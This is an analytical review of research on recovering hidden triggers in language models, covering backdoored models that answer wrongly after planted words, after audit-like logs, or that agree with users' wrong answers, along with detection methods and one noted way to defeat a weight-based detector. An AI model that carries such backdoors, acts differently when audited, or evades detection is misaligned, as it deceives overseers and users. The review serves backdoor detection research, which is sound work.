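The method did much worse when the target was hard to hint at. For arithmetic problems, the prompts meant to produce prime numbers did so about 15% of the time on all four models, which may be no more than the share of problems with a prime answer. A direct order raised the figure to 65.7% on Qwen3.5-27B. This suggests that much of the method's success on other targets came from the hints.

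Batorski and colleagues also had the language model write gibberish prompts, in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were meant to be nonsense. These are the success rates on the science questions, with coherent prompts first and gibberish second:

| Aim | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 32.2% / 29.3% | 31.9% / 29.3% | 33.3% / 35.6% | 54.4% / 55.2% |
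| Wrong answers | 81.5% / 81.9% | 79.3% / 82.6% | 79.3% / 76.3% | 72.2% / 63.3% |
| Option A | 68.2% / 63.0% | 63.9% / 38.2% | 69.7% / 52.6% | 99.7% / 56.7% |

The paper concludes that gibberish matches or beats coherent prompts for the first two aims, but gibberish did worse in four of those eight comparisons. Judging by the scores, the test set had about 90 questions, so several gaps are only one to three questions. Random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time, so the small models' results for wrong answers are also unimpressive.

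For option A, coherent prompts did better than gibberish ones on every model, and by 43 points on the largest. A hint about coming first needs intelligible words, so we would expect this result if models respond to the hint. The gibberish prompts kept up to about 20 ordinary English words and the rule about the answer format, so their success at the broader aims isn't evidence that the nonsense had any effect. A version with the nonsense removed would have been a useful control.

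### A learned prompt that can read as any text

An earlier experiment shows how completely a prompt's apparent text can differ from its function. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which consist of freely adjustable vectors. One way to read such a prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. The researchers chose the text that this reading should produce, and then trained the prompt to do an unrelated task:

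loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text's embeddings

The experiments used five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences. With γ = 0.01, the prompts on GPT-2 large generally read as the chosen text with at least 94% word overlap, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9% with an overlap of 98.1%. The main exception was classifying types of question, where the overlap was 86.1%. Four-token prompts were also harder to make read as the chosen text, with overlaps below 60%, presumably because they left less room to encode the task.

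This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest token. Suppose "lamp" has the embedding (2, 0) and "river" has (0, 2). The vector (2, 0.5) is nearest to "lamp", but the extra 0.5 can still influence the model. Small differences like this at every position can together make the model perform the task, even when the nearest tokens describe something else.

This trick doesn't work with trigger tokens, because the model receives exactly the embeddings of the tokens that people see. The result is still a reason to be careful with penalties, because if many prompts do the task about equally well, a penalty can select one that looks like almost anything. The prompt's appearance then reflects the penalty more than the task.

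### What a fair test would hold fixed

To separate the model's contribution from the set-up's, researchers could run the same search for several targets, keeping the number of positions, starting text, allowed tokens, penalty and number of rounds fixed. A word that appears for every target probably comes from the set-up, while a word that appears only for a related target is evidence about the model. The starting text should be arbitrary or unrelated to every target. Each search should be repeated from several such texts, since a single run may find an unusual solution.

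People who hadn't seen the searches could then match the triggers to the targets. With ten triggers and ten targets, random matching gets one right on average. A second baseline would be a program that matches them only by shared words. If people did better than the program, that would suggest a semantic relation they can recognise. The triggers would need to be about equally effective, because a trigger from a failed search may look meaningless only because the search found nothing.

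Repeating the test at several penalty weights would show at which weight the triggers become readable. If people can match triggers to their targets with no penalty, the penalty can't be what makes them readable. If people succeed only at higher weights, the model can respond to readable prompts, but the garbled ones may still work in another way. In either case, researchers would have to replace the recognisable words and run the model again, because readers can match a trigger to its target by a word that has no effect on the output.

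## Tests in which the true trigger is known

One way to check people's interpretations of triggers is to train a model to react to a particular word, phrase or condition, called a planted trigger. Researchers then see whether a method that isn't given the trigger can find it. Most of this work comes from computer security, where researchers worry that an attacker could plant a trigger in a model that other people use.

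Because researchers know the planted trigger, they can score a recovered string in three ways. It is an exact match if it contains the whole trigger phrase and a partial match if it contains part of it. It is scored as having only an effect if it makes the model behave as the trigger would, whatever words it contains. With an ordinary model, nobody can check for a match, so people have to infer what a string means from what it does, and tests with planted triggers show how often that inference is wrong.

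### Searching for "flower"

Graham and colleagues included a test of this kind in the ContextBench benchmark. They fine-tuned small Gemma 2 models on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by a short system log. Half of the logs contained the trigger, and the researchers trained the models to answer incorrectly when it appeared. The trigger was "flower" in one model, "blooming flower" in another and "lovely blooming flower" in a third.

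Two other models reacted to a condition. One answered wrongly when the log contained signs that somebody was auditing the model. The other, which came from earlier research, printed a fixed sentence after news headlines from July 2023 but behaved normally after headlines from 2017 to 2019.

The researchers told the searches which behaviour to aim for but not what caused it. Each search began with "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and swapped tokens for 50 rounds. These are the recovery rates:

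| Planted trigger | Search with a fluency penalty | Greedy coordinate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| flower | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| blooming flower | 0% | 0% |
| lovely blooming flower | 0% | 0% |
| Audit-like logs | 0% | 0% |
| Later news headlines | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

The difference in the first row may be a single string. The paper describes samples of 50, but a sample of 50 can't produce 5.1% or 2.5%. Those percentages would fit 2 out of 39 and 1 out of 40.

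Graham and colleagues think the longer phrases are hard because the search changes one token at a time and gets no reward until the phrase is complete. This invented example shows the problem:

| Text in the two positions | Probability of a wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| good luck | 10% | 2.3 |
| good flower | 10% | 2.3 |
| blooming luck | 10% | 2.3 |
| blooming flower | 90% | 0.1 |

No single-token swap improves on "good luck", so the search has no basis for keeping "flower" when it tries that word. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion pairs to try. Testing the real models with "flower" alone would show whether they, too, respond only to the full trigger.

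Some evidence suggests that models can treat a phrase as a unit. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a planted sequence of nine Latin tokens. In the first 10% to 20% of its layers, the model processes the tokens in order and combines them into one signal at the last position. If an incomplete phrase produces little of that signal, a search for the trigger would have almost nothing to guide it.

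For the audit-like logs, Graham and colleagues mixed each recovered string with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. It picked the recovered string every time. The researchers recovered strings much closer to the real triggers when they first trained a probe to recognise the trigger in the model's activations, and then searched for text that the probe responded to. These strings caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which someone examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't have.

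The headline model gave the most readable results. The penalised search found text such as "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies" and references to Navalny, Meta and AI chips. Single tokens sometimes triggered the behaviour. GPT-4o was told to rate generously, but its average rating was still only 1.1 out of 10.

Some of the strings also mentioned Omicron, a COVID variant that didn't appear in the training headlines. Omicron and the company name Meta both date from 2021, which falls between the two sets of headlines. The model had only learned to tell 2017–2019 headlines from July 2023 ones, so it may treat anything after 2019 as recent. If so, these strings reflect what the model learned better than the official description of the trigger does, and a low match score is partly due to an error in that description.

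### Strings that work without the trigger

The searches were better at finding strings that cause wrong answers than at finding the real triggers. Even for the longer phrases, the strings they found raised the models' error rate, though less reliably than the real triggers did.

Some of these strings simply distracted the model. One was "name an alphabet and all the letters", and another added a fill-in-the-blank question about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer. They might well distract a model with no planted trigger too. Running them on the original Gemma would test this.

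A stranger example begins "Japanese women embody and project strength and". This text made a model fail at science questions, but the researchers had trained the model to react to the password "flower", which has no obvious connection with the string. Someone who knew only about the string and the failures might conclude that the model had learned something about Japan or about women. Replacing the words one at a time might reveal some key tokens, which would explain why this string works but wouldn't lead anyone to "flower".

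Other researchers have also found that prompts can set off a planted behaviour without containing the planted trigger. In a 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that prompt search reproduced planted behaviours but never recovered the trigger, while a scan that used second derivatives recovered it 42% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the behaviour, wherever they appeared in the prompt, so planting one trigger can apparently create others.

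### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of searching for inputs. This avoids the problem of finding strings that produce the backdoor behavior but aren't the true trigger.

Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. After a planted phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with the user instead. The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but were followed by correct answers.

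If training taught the model to watch for "ledger", the early layers should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. To measure this, Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect model and applies the difference, ΔW, to each token's usual representation, x:

change for token k = average size of ΔW · x(k)

The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models, with no planted trigger, gave scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a group of clean models:

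z(k) = (change for k − average change for k in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 in the suspect model, and its scores in clean models average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, its z-score is 8, so it ranks far above "the". The method returns the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

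The table shows the results for six phrases. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model still agreed with the user's wrong answer after Khilar deleted the token in the second column:

| Planted phrase | Token returned with clean comparison models | Token returned with a "prefix-aware" reference | Wrong agreement after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith protocol | protocol | protocol | 0% |
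| Marble cascade | cascade | cascade | 0% |
| Violet ledger | ledger | record | 23% |
| Tundra beacon | undra | signal | 7% |
| Quartz lantern | lantern | lantern | 0% |
| Ember circuit | circuit | circuit | 0% |

The method found part of the trigger in all six cases when it used clean comparison models, whether those models had learned the same task or an unrelated one. Khilar also tried the raw scores on three phrases and found none of them.

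The "prefix-aware" reference was presumably a model that had seen similar prefixes in training. With this reference, the method returned "record" and "signal", which are close in meaning to the true trigger words, "ledger" and "beacon". But both words belong to decoys, and the model had been taught to answer correctly after those. Similarity in meaning to the true trigger therefore doesn't show that a word is part of it.

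The deletion results are the best evidence that the other words matter. Before deletion, the model agreed with the wrong answer on every prompt, and removing one token usually stopped this completely. The weights alone couldn't have shown this, because they record which words training singled out, not necessarily which words have an effect now. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked on 97% of prompts. In another model, which had lost the planted behaviour altogether, the trigger word still ranked first.

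Khilar also fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to new phrases. It returned part of the trigger in all 14 models tested, which came from two families. It doesn't return the whole phrase, and the part it returns can vary between training runs. For "Cobalt registry", one run gave "registry" and two gave "obalt". The models were small, with up to about half a billion parameters, and the method is easy to defeat. When Khilar penalised the score during training, the triggers worked as well as before, but the method returned neither of the two triggers it was tested on.

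### Triggers proposed by a language model

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, use a large language model to guess the trigger. Their method starts from the training data, a fifth of which contains the trigger, and works as follows:

1. Estimate which label the trigger is meant to produce.
2. Show Llama-3.3-70B examples with that label and ask what pattern might be responsible.
3. Have it add the pattern to texts with other labels.
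4. Run the classifier on the altered texts, report the scores to Llama, and let it revise the pattern.

In the published example, the planted trigger is "cf", and the data includes the phrase "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one". Llama lists abbreviations like "cf" as a possible pattern and puts "cf" in front of a favourable sentence about a film on grief. If the published scores are ordinary log-odds, the classifier, a version of BERT, then switches from over 99% probability for one label to over 99% for the other.

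This is an exact match, but the task was much easier than ContextBench's because the trigger was visible in the examples. Llama also supplied the readable wording, just as GPT-4o supplied some of the wording in the story test.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the guesses matched the planted triggers. Instead, they retrain the classifier on texts with the guessed pattern and the correct labels, then measure how often the trigger still works. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger (a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure), retraining cut the trigger's average success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. A guess that was too broad could also have lowered the rate. For example, retraining on many abbreviations, including "cf", would probably teach the classifier to ignore "cf". In one test of the sentence-structure trigger, accuracy on normal text fell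 from 90.6% to 70.3%, which suggests that the guess covered more than the trigger.

### Triggers defined by a topic

When the trigger is a topic, there is no exact string to recover, so the test is whether a method can name the right concept. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (August 2025), andrq, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to any request that involved fruit, combined fruit with snow sports, or combined astrology with prophetic language.

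The researchers looked for the trigger inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They took ordinary prompts without the trigger and worked out which features would make the fixed reply more likely if strengthened. They then read the labels that another program had given those features.

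For the fruit model, the top two features were about fruit and harvests. The best method also identified both parts of the snow-and-fruit condition. In the astrology test, one researcher designed the trigger and another, who knew only the reply, identified it.

The replies made this easier because they hinted at the triggers. The astrology reply was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", and the fruit reply mentioned fruit. The fruit features still appeared when only the words "I won't answer" were used, but the model had been trained on the full sentence, so the features could reflect the rest of the reply instead of the trigger.

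In the comments, Hua describes a model with a less revealing reply, which gave vague advice about getting up to speed when users mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The search instead led to complaints about a stressful job in finance, which also produced the advice. The researchers mostly discounted this case because the training hadn't gone as planned, but it is still a useful warning that a readable description of text that produces the behavior may not describe the planted trigger.

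The methods failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas and tried to recover the connection with peanuts. They found changes to the model's activations that produced the warning, but the features associated with those changes had no clear link to peanuts.

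In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviours without knowing in advance what they are. They train a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search for other prompts on which the two models differ. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when they merely mentioned the books.

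Prompts that met this condition scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 4. Another trigger required the user to claim to work for the federal government and to ask about policy, and its scores were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7. Someone reading the highest-scoring prompts could therefore find the right area but misjudge the exact condition, especially if none of the prompts fully met it.

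### Triggers that nobody planted

The warning about effects also applies to ordinary models. If many unrelated strings can produce a behaviour that has one planted cause, there is no reason to expect fewer when nobody planted a cause. Without a planted cause, the behaviour may not even have a single true trigger.

The low recovery rates apply less well to associations learned from ordinary text. A planted trigger is linked to its output arbitrarily, and researchers often train the model to ignore similar phrases, so a close guess may score no better than a distant one. Ordinary associations are usually more gradual. A search for text about the shape of the Earth can score higher with "earth" before it finds "spherical". A search method that fails to recover the planted trigger "blooming flower" may therefore still find words related to an ordinary target.

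Even a perfect recovery of "flower" would provide little evidence about whether trigger tokens tend to be related in meaning to their targets. "Flower" is a readable word, but its only connection to wrong answers to science questions is that the researchers paired them.

Some of the successful methods also depend on the trigger having been planted. Khilar's requires a version of the model from before the planting. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner tries to make a model repeat the training examples that contained the trigger, but an accidental trigger may have no such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models on the harder of its tasks.

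Models process planted triggers partly with the same components they use for ordinary text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that process planted language-switching triggers with those that normally encode the output language. Three to six heads appeared in both top-ten lists (an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43). But in the model with the Latin trigger, probes still classified the text as English through most of the later layers, so they did not detect the signal to switch to French as French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) finds that features that detect a planted trigger don't necessarily control the response.

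The closest thing to a test without a planted trigger is an experiment by andrq and colleagues on the unmodified Llama model. They asked for two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and checked whether their methods would point to Mars. A feature for Martian minerals reached the top ten at one of the three layers they tested, alongside features for clothing and biblical characters. They hadn't checked whether strengthening a Mars feature would produce the answer, so the weak result could mean that the method failed or that Mars was the wrong thing to look for.

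Models with public training data would allow a better test. Researchers could pick phrases that are nearly always followed by the same words in that data, confirm that the model has learned the link, and search for triggers with only the continuation as the target. The original phrase would be one known trigger that nobody had to plant.
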